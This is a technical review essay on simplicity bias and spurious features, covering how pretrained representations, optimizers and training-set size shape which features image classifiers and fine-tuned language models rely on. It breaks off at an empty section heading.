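# How pretrained representations change which features are simple for downstream learners

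## Simplicity bias, spurious features and pretrained networks

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks trained by gradient descent to rely on whichever predictive features are easiest for them to learn. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts a network's numerical weights in many small steps, each of which lowers the error on a set of examples. Most sets of examples allow more than one way of getting the answers right. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of telling white swans from bears. A classifier can use colour, which is easy to compute and fails only on polar bears, or shape, which is harder to compute and almost always right.

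Engineers now usually adapt a network already trained on a large general dataset instead of training one from random weights. The easiest feature for a pretrained network to learn may not be the easiest for a randomly initialized one, and this difference can determine whether the finished classifier works outside its training data.

### The feature extractor and the last layer

An image or text classifier has two parts. The feature extractor, which is nearly all of the network, turns an input x into a vector of numbers called the representation. The last layer, or head, is linear. For each class, it multiplies every number in the representation by a weight and adds up the results, and the class with the highest total is the output. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) write the classifier as f(x) =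 vᵀg_B(x), where g_B is the extractor with weights B and v holds the weights of the head. A linear head can do very little on its own, because it can separate two classes only if some weighted sum of the representation separates them.

The usual way to train a network is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which means choosing the weights θ that minimize the average loss over the n training examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ). The loss ℓ measures how far the prediction for xᵢ is from the correct label yᵢ. Every example counts equally, and the loss does not depend on which property of the input produced a correct answer.

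Pretraining means first training the extractor on a large dataset collected for another or more general purpose. For images, this dataset has usually been ImageNet, which contains about 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers commonly use the pretrained extractor in one of two ways. Linear probing freezes the extractor at its pretrained weights B₀ and trains only a new head v. Full fine-tuning updates both v and B by gradient descent, with B starting at B₀.

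Kumar and colleagues point out that full fine-tuning minimizes the same training loss as training from scratch, on the same examples, and that the two differ only in their initial weights. So if a fine-tuned network ends up using a different feature from a network trained from scratch, the initial weights are responsible.

How much pretraining helps also depends on the test data. Kumar and colleagues cite a ResNet-50 (a standard image network) whose accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, rose from 94% to 98% with pretraining on unlabelled ImageNet images. Those test images were in-distribution, meaning they came from the same distribution as the training data. An ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 got 82% on STL, a similar dataset that is out-of-distribution because it comes from a different source.

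### Core and spurious features

The most common test bed for this subject is the Waterbirds dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are in front of an ocean or a lake, and 95% of the landbirds are in front of a forest.

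The bird itself is the core feature: a property of the input that determines the label and stays predictive when conditions change. The background is a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but not everywhere. Label and background together define four groups, with the sizes that Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, list:

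| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 4% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22% |

(A reader who checks these may find the same four numbers against the groups in another order in Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. Sagawa and colleagues, who built the dataset, give 56 as the number of waterbirds on land, which settles it.)

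A classifier that used only the background would get 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) right, but it would get every landbird on water and every waterbird on land wrong. Average accuracy doesn't show these failures, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any combination of label and spurious attribute. Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in the test set so that worst-group accuracy could be measured on more than a few images.

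Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with ERM until it fitted the training images perfectly. It reached 97.3% average accuracy (weighting the groups as in the training data) and 60.0% on the worst group. When they stopped after a single pass through the training images, the network scored 93.8% and 6.7%, close to what a pure background classifier would score. Both networks started from ImageNet weights, so pretraining alone does not prevent poor worst-group accuracy.

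The other widely used dataset is CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The task is to predict whether the person is blond, and the spurious feature is gender, since 94% of the blond people are women and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, ERM reached 94.8% average accuracy but 41.1% on the worst group.

### How strong the bias is

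The usual explanation for the Waterbirds result is that water and trees are easier to learn than a bird's anatomy. Testing this requires a measure of how easy a feature is to learn, which natural photographs don't provide. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier work demonstrated simplicity bias on semi-synthetic images because there was no general, rigorous definition of a feature.

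Shah and colleagues built their data so that they could measure a feature's complexity by counting the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible from that feature alone. The boundary needs one piece if all positive examples lie above zero and all negative ones below, and four if the two classes alternate in five bands along the axis.

They then generated examples with one simple coordinate and many banded ones, each sufficient for perfect accuracy by itself, and trained several kinds of network on them. To see which coordinates a trained network used, they shuffled a coordinate's values across examples, which breaks its link to the label and leaves everything else in place. Accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the simple coordinate, but the predictions did not change when they shuffled all the banded coordinates at once, even when there were 249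 of them. The networks were able to learn the bands, since they reached 100% accuracy with the same number of examples once the simple coordinate was removed.

More surprising, to my mind and probably most readers', is what happened when the simple feature was also the worse one.

In this version, the simple coordinate could classify only 95% of examples correctly, while each banded coordinate could classify all of them. The networks still did not use the banded coordinates and reached about 95% test accuracy, even after an extensive search over learning rates and other training settings.

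In the image version of the experiment, Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten 0 from MNIST above a CIFAR-10 car, or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy from the digit alone, and their predictions did not depend on the vehicle, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when the vehicle was the only usable cue.

Later work calls such stacked images Dominoes. Kirichenko and colleagues use three kinds, all with an MNIST zero or one in the top half as the spurious feature. The bottom half, the core feature, is an MNIST seven or nine, a Fashion-MNIST coat or dress, or a CIFAR-10 car or truck. They also vary how often the two halves agree in training. At 100% agreement, worst-group accuracy was 0% because the network classified mismatched pairs by the top digit. At 99% and 95%, the networks learned the core feature well.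 In many cases, retraining only the last layer recovers the core feature even if the network's original predictions didn't use it.

These datasets were deliberately built with a stark gap between the easy feature and the hard one. Shah and colleagues separately hypothesize that spurious features in natural data are simple, but the definitions don't require this. In CelebA, the core feature is hair colour and the spurious feature is gender, and it is far from obvious that gender is easier to read from a portrait than hair colour.

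### What "simple" measures

Counting straight pieces is only one way to measure simplicity. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) observe in *Complexity Matters* that different papers use drastically different notions of an easy feature, some based on how much noise it carries. They measure how long gradient-based training takes to learn the feature. They compare two functions of d inputs, where each input is +1 or −1. A parity function multiplies all the inputs together. A staircase function adds up x₁, x₁x₂, x₁x₂x₃ and so on, so learning the early terms helps with the later ones. Training time grows exponentially with d for parity but only polynomially for the staircase, even though parity has the shorter formula. A short formula therefore doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will learn a feature quickly.

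Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, bring in the amount of data. They treat learning as compression: the learner has to describe a model and then, using that model, describe the N training labels. It picks the model p with the smallest total

L(p) + N · D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label that the model's imperfect predictions cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a background model costs 100 bits and wastes 0.2 bits per label, while a bird model costs 1,100 bits and wastes none. The background model is cheaper overall until N reaches 5,000, and after that the bird model is.

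On this account, more data helps a learner avoid a simple shortcut, but it can also hurt. If the training images carry a complex clue to where each one came from, and that clue improves prediction, a learner with enough data will eventually use it and lose accuracy on images from new places. Marty and colleagues tested both cases on coloured MNIST digits, some with small watermarks, and found that networks moved between features along the same path as the ideal compressor.

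Simplicity bias can protect a network as well as mislead it, and many theorists also use it to explain why networks generalize at all. The survey *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) finds a gap in that argument, because classical theory proves a link between generalization and the simplicity of a whole class of models, but the newer accounts have no such proof for the simplicity of an individual model.

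### Starting from a pretrained representation

The description length L(p) depends on both the learner and the feature. Marty and colleagues note that a learning algorithm can contain prior knowledge of the task, which changes how many bits it takes to describe a model. A pretrained representation is a plausible source of such knowledge. If it reduced the description length of the bird model in the example above from 1,100 bits to 300, the learner would switch away from the background at 1,000 images instead of 5,000.

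Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, report that pretraining reversed a network's preference for the shortcut. They trained a ResNet-18 to tell cats from dogs on images in which 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs were dark. The network depended on fur colour when it started from random weights, but depended more on the animal when it started from ImageNet weights. This is about as favourable a case as one could design, because ImageNet contains labelled cats and dogs, so pretraining had more or less taught the task already. On Waterbirds, an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 still leaned slightly towards the shortcut. Its test predictions agreed with the shortcut label about 83% of the time and with the true label about 82%.

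Pretraining can also replace one shortcut with another. Shah, Park and colleagues (2022), in *ModelDiff*, compared classifiers trained from scratch on Waterbirds with classifiers fine-tuned on the same dataset from ImageNet weights. Two changes to the images had modest effects, in opposite directions for the two groups. Adding a yellow patch raised the from-scratch models' average confidence in "landbird" by 12% and lowered the pretrained models' by 4%. Adding a human face to the background lowered the from-scratch models' confidence by 1% and raised the pretrained models' by 4%.

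Much of the later evidence concerns CLIP, an image model from OpenAI that learns from captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet and trained two extractors together, one for images and one for text. Each training step computes the similarity of all N × N possible pairings in a batch of N image-text pairs, then raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the rest. The trained model can classify images with no task-specific training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a sentence such as "A photo of a dog." for every class, the text extractor turns each sentence into a vector, and the predicted class is the one whose vector is closest to the image's. These text vectors act as the weights of a linear last layer.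 The best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50 without using any of ImageNet's labelled training examples. It also lost much less accuracy under distribution shift than ImageNet models of equal accuracy, an advantage called effective robustness.

Zero-shot use partly avoids the choice between features because the user names the concept, but labelled examples leave that choice open. Radford and colleagues remark that a single image usually contains many visual concepts and that many hypotheses fit a few examples equally well. On average, a linear classifier on CLIP's own representation needed four labelled examples per class to match the zero-shot classifier. Anyone who trains on examples, whether with a linear probe or by full fine-tuning, again faces the choice between the birds and their backgrounds, except that the learner now works from the pretrained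 representation. Calling a feature simple is therefore incomplete without saying which representation the learner starts from.

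## How a representation sets which feature is learned first

A linear head on a frozen representation is the simplest learner that shows the effect. Suppose a pretrained extractor reduces every bird photo to two numbers. The first is a·c, where c is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The second is b·s, where s is +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. The label is y = c, and s agrees with y on 95% of the training images, as in Waterbirds. Pretraining sets only the scales a and b.

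### Two features at two scales

The head computes f = w₁·a·c + w₂·b·s. Both weights start at zero, and gradient descent lowers the average of ½(y − f)². The first step moves each weight in proportion to the average product of its input and the label. For w₁ this average is a, because c always equals y. For w₂ it is 0.9·b, because s·y is +1 on 95% of the images and −1 on the other 5%. Putting these weights back into f gives an early output proportional to

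a²·c + 0.9·b²·s.

Each feature's scale affects learning twice, because a larger input produces a larger gradient, and the resulting change in the weight then has a larger effect on the output.

In a "background-heavy" representation with a = 0.1 and b = 1, the early output is proportional to 0.01·c + 0.9·s, so the background contributes 90 times as much as the bird. In a "bird-heavy" representation with a = 1 and b = 0.3, the early output is proportional to c + 0.081·s, so the bird contributes about 12 times as much as the background. The two representations contain the same information, and a linear classifier can read either feature perfectly from either of them.

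With unlimited time and data, both heads also learn the same classifier, f = c, with w₁ = 1/a and w₂ = 0. The scales matter because real training stops early, penalizes large weights and uses a limited number of images. The table shows the effect of each of these in the example. "Mismatched" images are those whose background disagrees with the bird.

| | Background-heavy (a = 0.1, b = 1) | Bird-heavy (a = 1, b = 0.3) |
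|---|---|---|
| Steps until mismatched images come out right (step size 1) | 337 | 1 |
| Weight penalty that keeps them wrong forever | anything above 0.0021 | none |
| Final output if the training set has no mismatched images | 0.99·s + 0.01·c | 0.92·c + 0.08·s |

The background-heavy head gets 95% of the training images right after one step and stays at 95% until step 337, so stopping in between gives a background classifier. The second row uses the usual weight decay penalty, (μ/2)(w₁² + w₂²). This discourages using the bird feature in the background-heavy representation, because the feature is so faint that reading it takes a weight of 10. In the last row, a random draw of 20 images has a 36% chance of containing no mismatched image. When that happens, c and s are identical throughout the training set, and more training on the same images can't separate them.

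The shared optimum also requires noise-free features. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to both coordinates has the same effect on the solution as a weight penalty of 0.01. With this noise, even the best linear head on the background-heavy representation gets nearly all mismatched images wrong, however long it trains.

### Variance and kernel eigenvalues

The same arithmetic works for a representation with thousands of coordinates. Any zero-centred representation has a set of perpendicular principal directions along which its coordinates are uncorrelated. If the variance along one of them is λ, each gradient step of size η multiplies the remaining error in that direction's weight by 1 − ηλ. The head therefore learns high-variance directions faster than low-variance ones. The background-heavy representation has variances of about 1.008 and 0.0019. With a step size of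 1, the head learns the first direction, which is nearly pure background, almost completely in one step. Each step removes only 0.19% of the remaining error along the second direction, which separates the bird from the background.

One can also describe this by comparing images instead of directions. A gradient step on an image with representation z changes the output for another image z′ in proportion to their inner product, z·z′, which is called the kernel. Consider two waterbirds, one on water and one on land. In the background-heavy representation, their inner product is 0.01 − 1 = −0.99, so a step that improves the head's prediction for one waterbird worsens it for the other. In the bird-heavy representation, it is 1 − 0.09 = 0.91, so a step that improves one prediction also improves the other. The kernel's nonzero eigenvalues, averaged over the data, equal the variances along the principal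 directions.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) shows pairs of Waterbirds images that lie close together in the representations of CLIP and of a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. The paired images share a background even when the birds look very different. This is what we would expect if background strongly influenced the representations, though a few selected pairs don't measure how strong that influence is.

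When the whole network is trained, the neural tangent kernel replaces the inner product. It measures how much a gradient step on one example changes the output on another. As Lim and colleagues explain, under squared loss the error along a kernel eigenvector with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is time. For a full network, this holds only in the limit of extreme width, where the weights barely move and the kernel stays constant. A linear head on a frozen representation doesn't need this limit, because its kernel can't change.

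Fazla and Hashemi prove a general version of the worked example in the wide-network limit. Let α be the share of training examples on which the spurious feature agrees with the label, and let βˢ and βᶜ be the strengths of the spurious and core features. If

βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ,

then there is an initial period in which the network's expected output has the wrong sign on every mismatched example. At α = 0.95 the factor 2α − 1 is 0.9, as above, with b² and a² as the two strengths. They also trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and showed it birds and backgrounds separately as training went on. Its outputs for the backgrounds settled much sooner than its outputs for the birds, though they measured this only on landbirds over land, where the two cues agree.

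Frequency matters as well as scale. Lim and colleagues model the training data as clusters, one for each combination of attributes, and show that directions pointing towards the more populous clusters have larger eigenvalues. They also measured how well labels aligned with the top eigenvectors of a pretrained ResNet-18's kernel, using 500 training images each from Waterbirds and CelebA. On both datasets, the shortcut labels aligned better than the true ones. They had found the shortcuts by manually inspecting the network's predictions on test images, so the result supports the kernel account of why the network followed them, but doesn't show that anyone could have identified them beforehand.

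### Margins

Most classifiers are trained with cross-entropy loss instead of squared loss, and cross-entropy keeps falling as outputs on the correct side grow, even after every training example is classified correctly. When a linear classifier can separate the data, long training moves it towards the maximum-margin solution, which leaves the widest possible gap between the boundary and the nearest examples. Equivalently, this solution has the smallest weights that give every example an output of at least 1 on the correct side.

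A preference for small weights favours prominent features. In the background-heavy representation, classifying by the bird takes a weight of 10, or 100 when squared. Classifying by the background takes a weight of 1, but it gets the mismatched images wrong. Now suppose that every training image also has a private coordinate of size 1, which lets the head memorize it. Correcting a mismatched image takes a private weight of 2, or 4 when squared. Using the background and memorizing k mismatched images then gives a sum of squared weights of 1 + 4k, which is less than the bird's 100 for up to 24 images. In the bird-heavy representation, the sum is 1 for the bird and at least 11 for the background, so using the bird takes smaller weights however many images are mismatched. The memorizing solution resembles Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds network, which fitted every training image but did poorly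 on the worst test group.

Lim and colleagues argue that this pull towards wide margins, which earlier work treated as the main cause of shortcut learning, can't be the only cause. They analysed a training method that penalizes large outputs and so removes the reward for widening the margin. As the penalty grows, the decision boundary of a linear network approaches the one that squared loss produces, which still tilts towards the shortcut. The tilt comes from the spread within each cluster, which has the same effect as the added noise in the worked example. When they made the clusters very tight, the boundary no longer depended on how many examples each cluster held.

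### Nonlinear networks

Once training has finished, linear models seem to be less sensitive to scale than nonlinear networks, despite what the example may suggest. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) embedded two features in 100-dimensional inputs and multiplied each by a chosen factor, much like a and b. Compared with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data, linear models were nearly unbiased, while networks with a single hidden layer of nonlinear units (ReLU or tanh) relied too much on the amplified feature. With enough amplification, these networks favoured a shortcut that was right less often than the core feature. Deeper networks were more biased.

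Image classifiers behaved similarly. A ResNet-18 classifying pictures of a circle and a square relied on whichever shape covered more pixels, even when that shape's colour was the less reliable cue. On Waterbirds, enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or removing the background's colour raised accuracy on images where the bird and background were mismatched. The same effect appeared in ImageNet-pretrained models.

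A linear probe trained to convergence on plenty of data may therefore end up much less biased than its early training steps suggest. There is less reason to expect this of full fine-tuning, because the network is nonlinear and training also changes the representation.

### Available, prominent and used

Three properties of a feature are easily confused. A feature is linearly available if a linear classifier can read it from the frozen representation. It is prominent if it accounts for a large share of the representation's variance. It is used if changing it changes the classifier's output. Hermann and colleagues and Lim and colleagues use "availability" for something closer to prominence. In the background-heavy representation, the bird is linearly available but not prominent, and a head whose training is stopped early hardly uses it.

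Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, separated the three experimentally. They trained a small network on strings of 32 binary inputs to report two features through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. The network learned both perfectly, so its last hidden layer made both linearly available. They measured prominence as the fraction of that layer's variance each feature could explain. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, report that the easy feature explained over 50% and the hard one about 5%. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, fastest while the network was learning the hard one.

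They then froze these networks and trained new classifiers on top, as a small-scale version of pretraining. The new label depended equally on both features, but in the test examples the two features predicted different labels. The classifiers relied on both features about equally when both were only weakly predictive, but strongly favoured the easy one when both were highly predictive. This is the most direct test of the idea in this section, because the features were equally available and equally informative but differed in how the network represented them. However, both the networks and the tasks were tiny.

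Lampinen and colleagues varied the pretraining by training some networks on the hard feature alone until they had learned it, and only then adding the easy one. This narrowed the gap in variance between the two features, but the easy one still dominated. Part of the remaining gap arises because a network can compute an odd-or-even sum through several different intermediate steps, which spread the feature's variance over many directions. When they counted all the variance due to the hard feature's inputs, the gap closed, and sometimes reversed slightly, in the networks that had learned the hard feature first. It stayed large in the networks that had learned both together. Teaching a complex feature first would probably not be enough to make it prominent.

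A network can represent a harder feature more strongly than an easier one. ResNets trained to classify the colour, texture and shape of single objects learned colour first but represented shape most strongly. This bias toward shape disappeared when images contained several objects and the labels were binary.

The networks discussed so far were trained to output every feature, but ordinary training uses a single label. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) studied which features a network keeps when several could predict that label. Each of their images showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. A linear classifier on the upper layers of a randomly initialized network decoded colour best, then shape, then texture. They then trained networks on labels that two of the features each predicted perfectly. Networks given colour and shape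 kept mainly colour, and networks given shape and texture kept mainly shape. In both cases, the networks mainly kept the feature that had been easier to decode before training. In some layers, the other feature became harder to decode than it had been before training.

They also made the easy feature less reliable than the hard one, which required combining inputs nonlinearly. A five-layer network still relied more on the easy feature when it matched the label 80% of the time and the hard feature matched it 90% of the time. Probes could read the hard feature from the last hidden layer only when the network was using it, and nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones. This result is less encouraging than Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that retraining the last layer often recovers an unused core feature.

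Hermann and Lampinen suggest that this suppression may explain why pretraining helps some tasks more than others, since pretraining may weaken the features that a later task needs. They didn't test this by pretraining networks on one task and transferring them to another.

### The amount of data

The kernel account measures simplicity by the number of training steps. In the description-length account of Marty and colleagues, what counts is the number of examples. They estimate the cost of describing a model by training it on larger and larger sets and adding up its excess errors on the examples that come next. A feature that a network picks up from a few examples has a low cost. The learner switches from the spurious model to the core model once the training set exceeds

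N* = (L_core − L_spurious) / (D_spurious − D_core),

where L and D are, as before, a model's description cost and its extra bits per label.

The formula predicted the switching points on the coloured digits well, with a correlation of 0.976 between predicted and observed points across all the settings. Networks switched from colour to digit shape earlier when colour was a less reliable cue, and switched from digit shape to watermarks later when they had more watermark patterns to memorize. The switches were more gradual than in the theory, probably because a network can use two features at once.

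Applying this to pretraining is also an inference. Marty and colleagues propose in one paragraph of their discussion that pretraining makes the core model simpler, but they trained only small networks, starting from random weights.

Their formula also shows that the proposal is incomplete, because N* depends on the difference between the two models' description lengths, and pretraining may shorten both. In the earlier invented example, where the switch came at 5,000 images, saving 50 bits on each model would not move it. The switch comes earlier only if pretraining shortens the bird model by more than it shortens the background model. For language models, researchers have used probes to measure such description lengths, which they call extractability.

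### The choice of optimizer

How easily a network learns a feature also depends on the training algorithm. Suppose the background-heavy representation is trained with a rule that moves every weight by the same amount, using only the sign of the gradient. Theorists often study this rule as a simplified version of Adam, the long-standing default optimizer for deep networks. Both weights grow at the same rate, so the early output is proportional to a·c + b·s. The background's lead falls from 90:1 under gradient descent to 10:1, and the bird's lead in the bird-heavy representation falls from about 12:1 to about 3:1. Evening out learning speeds shrinks the lead of the more prominent feature, which helps if that feature is spurious and hurts if it is the core feature.

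*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) studies Muon, a newer optimizer popular for its speed. Muon treats each update to a weight matrix as a combination of separate directions and gives them all the same size. In the paper's simplified linear networks, plain gradient descent learns the strongest direction first and then the others in turn, while a simplified Muon learns them all at once and at the same rate.

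Their test used handwritten digits with one extra bright pixel whose position also indicated the class. They trained one small convolutional network with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples, and another with Muon. After training, when the pixel and the digit disagreed, the SGD network mostly followed the digit and the Muon network mostly followed the pixel. They then varied the pixel's brightness, which is b in the worked example. SGD reached higher accuracy on digits alone when the pixel was faint, and Muon did when it was bright. These are peak accuracies during training, so achieving them would require knowing when to stop. With either optimizer, linear probes could recover both the digit and the pixel from the last hidden layer throughout training, so the networks differed in how strongly they represented and used each feature.

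Earlier papers argued that SGD's simplicity bias makes it worse than Adam or Muon when the data contain spurious features. Dragutinović and colleagues found that this depends on whether the core feature or the spurious one is stronger in the data. They trained every network from random weights, and each experiment took minutes on one graphics processor. If the same holds for fine-tuning, the best optimizer would depend on whether pretraining left the core feature or the spurious one more prominent. Nobody in this line of work has tested this yet.

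## Predicting which feature a fine-tuned language model will use

Language models allow a more direct test of these ideas than photographs do, because researchers can write sentences that vary a grammatical property and a superficial one separately. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) started from two findings that seemed to conflict. Classifiers could identify who did what to whom from the activations of BERT, a pretrained language model from Google, with over 90% accuracy. But after BERT was fine-tuned on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence entails the second, it treated "the lawyer followed the judge" as entailing "the judge followed the lawyer" because the words were the same. Word overlap is a spurious feature in MNLI, where about 90% of the overlapping pairs are labelled as entailment.

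Lovering and colleagues proposed that two quantities predict which feature a fine-tuned model will use: how easily each feature can be read after pretraining, and how many training examples contradict the spurious feature.

### Measuring extractability

A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from a network's representation. Its accuracy is a poor measure of how easy the property is to read, because a probe with enough training data can learn almost anything. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, count bits instead. Imagine a sender who has both the representations and the labels, and a receiver who has only the representations. The sender transmits the labels as follows:

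1. They agree on a type of probe and a training procedure, and divide the examples into blocks that grow in size.
2. The sender transmits the first block's labels without any model, at log₂K bits per label for K classes.
3. Both train the same probe on that block.
4. The sender encodes the next block using the probe's predictions. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂p bits, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a confident mistake costs a lot.
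5. Both retrain the probe on everything sent so far and continue with the next block.

If the first block has t₁ labels and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks, the total is

L = t₁·log₂K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels of block i+1 | their representations).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 800 yes-or-no labels in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 400. For an easy feature, the probe gives every correct label a probability of 0.99 after training on the first block, and the total code length is about 110 bits. For a harder feature, the probability is still 0.5 after the first block, then rises to 0.7 after the second and 0.99 after the third. The total is about 309 bits, even though both probes end up equally good. A shorter code means the feature is more extractable. Marty and colleagues' description lengths come from a version of this procedure.

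Voita and Titov tested their measure on ELMo, an older pretrained language model, using two sets of labels. One gave each word's part of speech, and the other gave every distinct word a random tag. At the lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but sending them took 302 kilobits, compared with 173 for the parts of speech.

### Extractability and counterexamples

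Lovering and colleagues first ran their test on artificial sequences of ten numbers, using a small recurrent network with no pretraining. The spurious feature was always whether the sequence contained the number 2. When the core feature was whether it contained a 1, the two were about equally extractable, and the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples were counterexamples, meaning that they had the spurious feature without the core one. When the core feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, its code was about 1,000 times as long as the spurious feature's, and the network kept making errors even when a large share of the training examples were counterexamples. (That code was also about twice as long as sending the labels with no model at all. Probes trained on the small early blocks had overfitted and made confident mistakes.)

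They then fine-tuned pretrained models to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The core feature was a rule of English, such as agreement between subject and verb. The spurious feature was something like sentence length, tense or the presence of a particular word. They built 20 such pairs, each starting from 2,000 training sentences in which both features were present or both absent, and replaced between 0% and 50% of these with counterexamples. For each pair, they recorded the lowest rate of counterexamples at which the model classified almost perfectly (an F-score above 0.99), and compared it with the ratio

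code length of the spurious feature / code length of the core feature.

A high ratio means the core feature is relatively easy to extract, so the hypothesis predicts a negative correlation between the ratio and the rate of counterexamples needed. The table gives the rank correlations for this ratio and three alternatives.

| Model | Ratio | Difference | Spurious feature alone | Core feature alone |
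|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.84 | −0.71 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.73 | −0.73 | 0.14 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.74 | −0.27 | 0.48 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.52 | −0.45 | −0.08 |
| Recurrent network on GloVe word vectors | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.49 | 0.36 |

For some feature pairs with high ratios, the fine-tuned model used the core feature even when the training data contained no counterexamples, and so nothing in the data favoured that feature. The difference between code lengths predicted which feature the model would use about as well as the ratio did, and it is closer to the quantity in Marty and colleagues' formula.

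For BERT and RoBERTa, much of the ratio's predictive power came from the spurious feature. In BERT, core features took between 93 and 443 bits to extract and spurious features took between 12 and 3,421, so the spurious features account for most of the variation in the ratio. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that it is hard to stop a model from using an easy shortcut than it is evidence that making a core feature more extractable would help.

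There are two other reasons for caution. Lovering and colleagues measured code lengths by fine-tuning the whole pretrained network on each feature separately, rather than freezing it, so their measure is how quickly the whole network learns a feature by itself. That is a reasonable definition of "easy for this learner", but it makes the result less surprising than a prediction from the frozen representation would be. The natural-language tests also left out sentences with the core feature but not the spurious one, because these are often hard to write, so a classifier that required *both* features would have passed.

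### Reinforcement learning

Developers often follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates text and training makes high-scoring text more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test in this setting with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The model had to continue a film review positively if the prompt had the core feature and negatively if it did not, and a separate sentiment classifier scored the continuations. In one task, the core feature was a rating above 6 out of 10 at the start of the prompt, and the spurious feature was the word "review" before the rating.

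When the training prompts contained no counterexamples, average reward on test prompts where the features disagreed rose with the relative extractability of the core feature. With the most extractable core features, the model needed no counterexamples to earn high reward on prompts with only the spurious feature. With three core features that were harder to extract, it needed counterexample rates of 1%, 5% and 50%.

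Cruz and colleagues also tested prompts with only the core feature. Counterexamples raised the reward in the rating task, but in most of the other tasks the model did not learn to rely on the core feature alone. The researchers suggest that it may have learned a separate response for each kind of training prompt. In the hardest task, with many counterexamples, reward also fell sharply on prompts with both features, perhaps because the model had learned to write negative text every time. They excluded runs that failed on prompts with neither feature and tested only a handful of tasks, so this evidence is much weaker than that from the supervised experiments.

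### How much pretraining it takes

If pretraining determines how extractable a feature is, more pretraining should change which feature a fine-tuned model uses. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (*Learning Which Features Matter*, 2020) tested this by pretraining twelve versions of RoBERTa, a model with BERT's architecture, on between 1 million and 1 billion words. They compared these with the public RoBERTa, which they estimate was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

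They fine-tuned each model on 20 ambiguous tasks. Each task paired one of four linguistic features, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", with one of five surface features, such as whether the sentence contains "the". The two features always agreed in the training sentences and always disagreed in the test sentences, so the predictions showed which one the model had used. Control tasks with only one feature to learn tested whether each model could learn that feature at all.

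Most models passed most of the controls, including those pretrained on very little text. In the ambiguous tasks, however, only the 30-billion-word model showed a consistent tendency towards linguistic features, and even it often used the surface feature. Warstadt and colleagues then replaced up to 1% of the training data with counterexamples:

| Words of pretraining | Counterexamples needed before linguistic features began to win |
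|---|---|
| 1 million | more than 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion | close to none |

They conclude that pretraining teaches a model to represent linguistic features early and to prefer them much later. A simpler reading, based on extractability, is that later pretraining makes features the model already represents steadily easier to extract. The controls can't distinguish between these readings because they measured final accuracy, which was near its ceiling for most features, rather than how quickly each model reached it.

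The particular surface feature also mattered, and evidently not every surface feature is easy for a pretrained language model to use. Most of the models ignored sentence length even without counterexamples, but strongly favoured capitalization over any linguistic feature.

### Counterexamples in ordinary datasets

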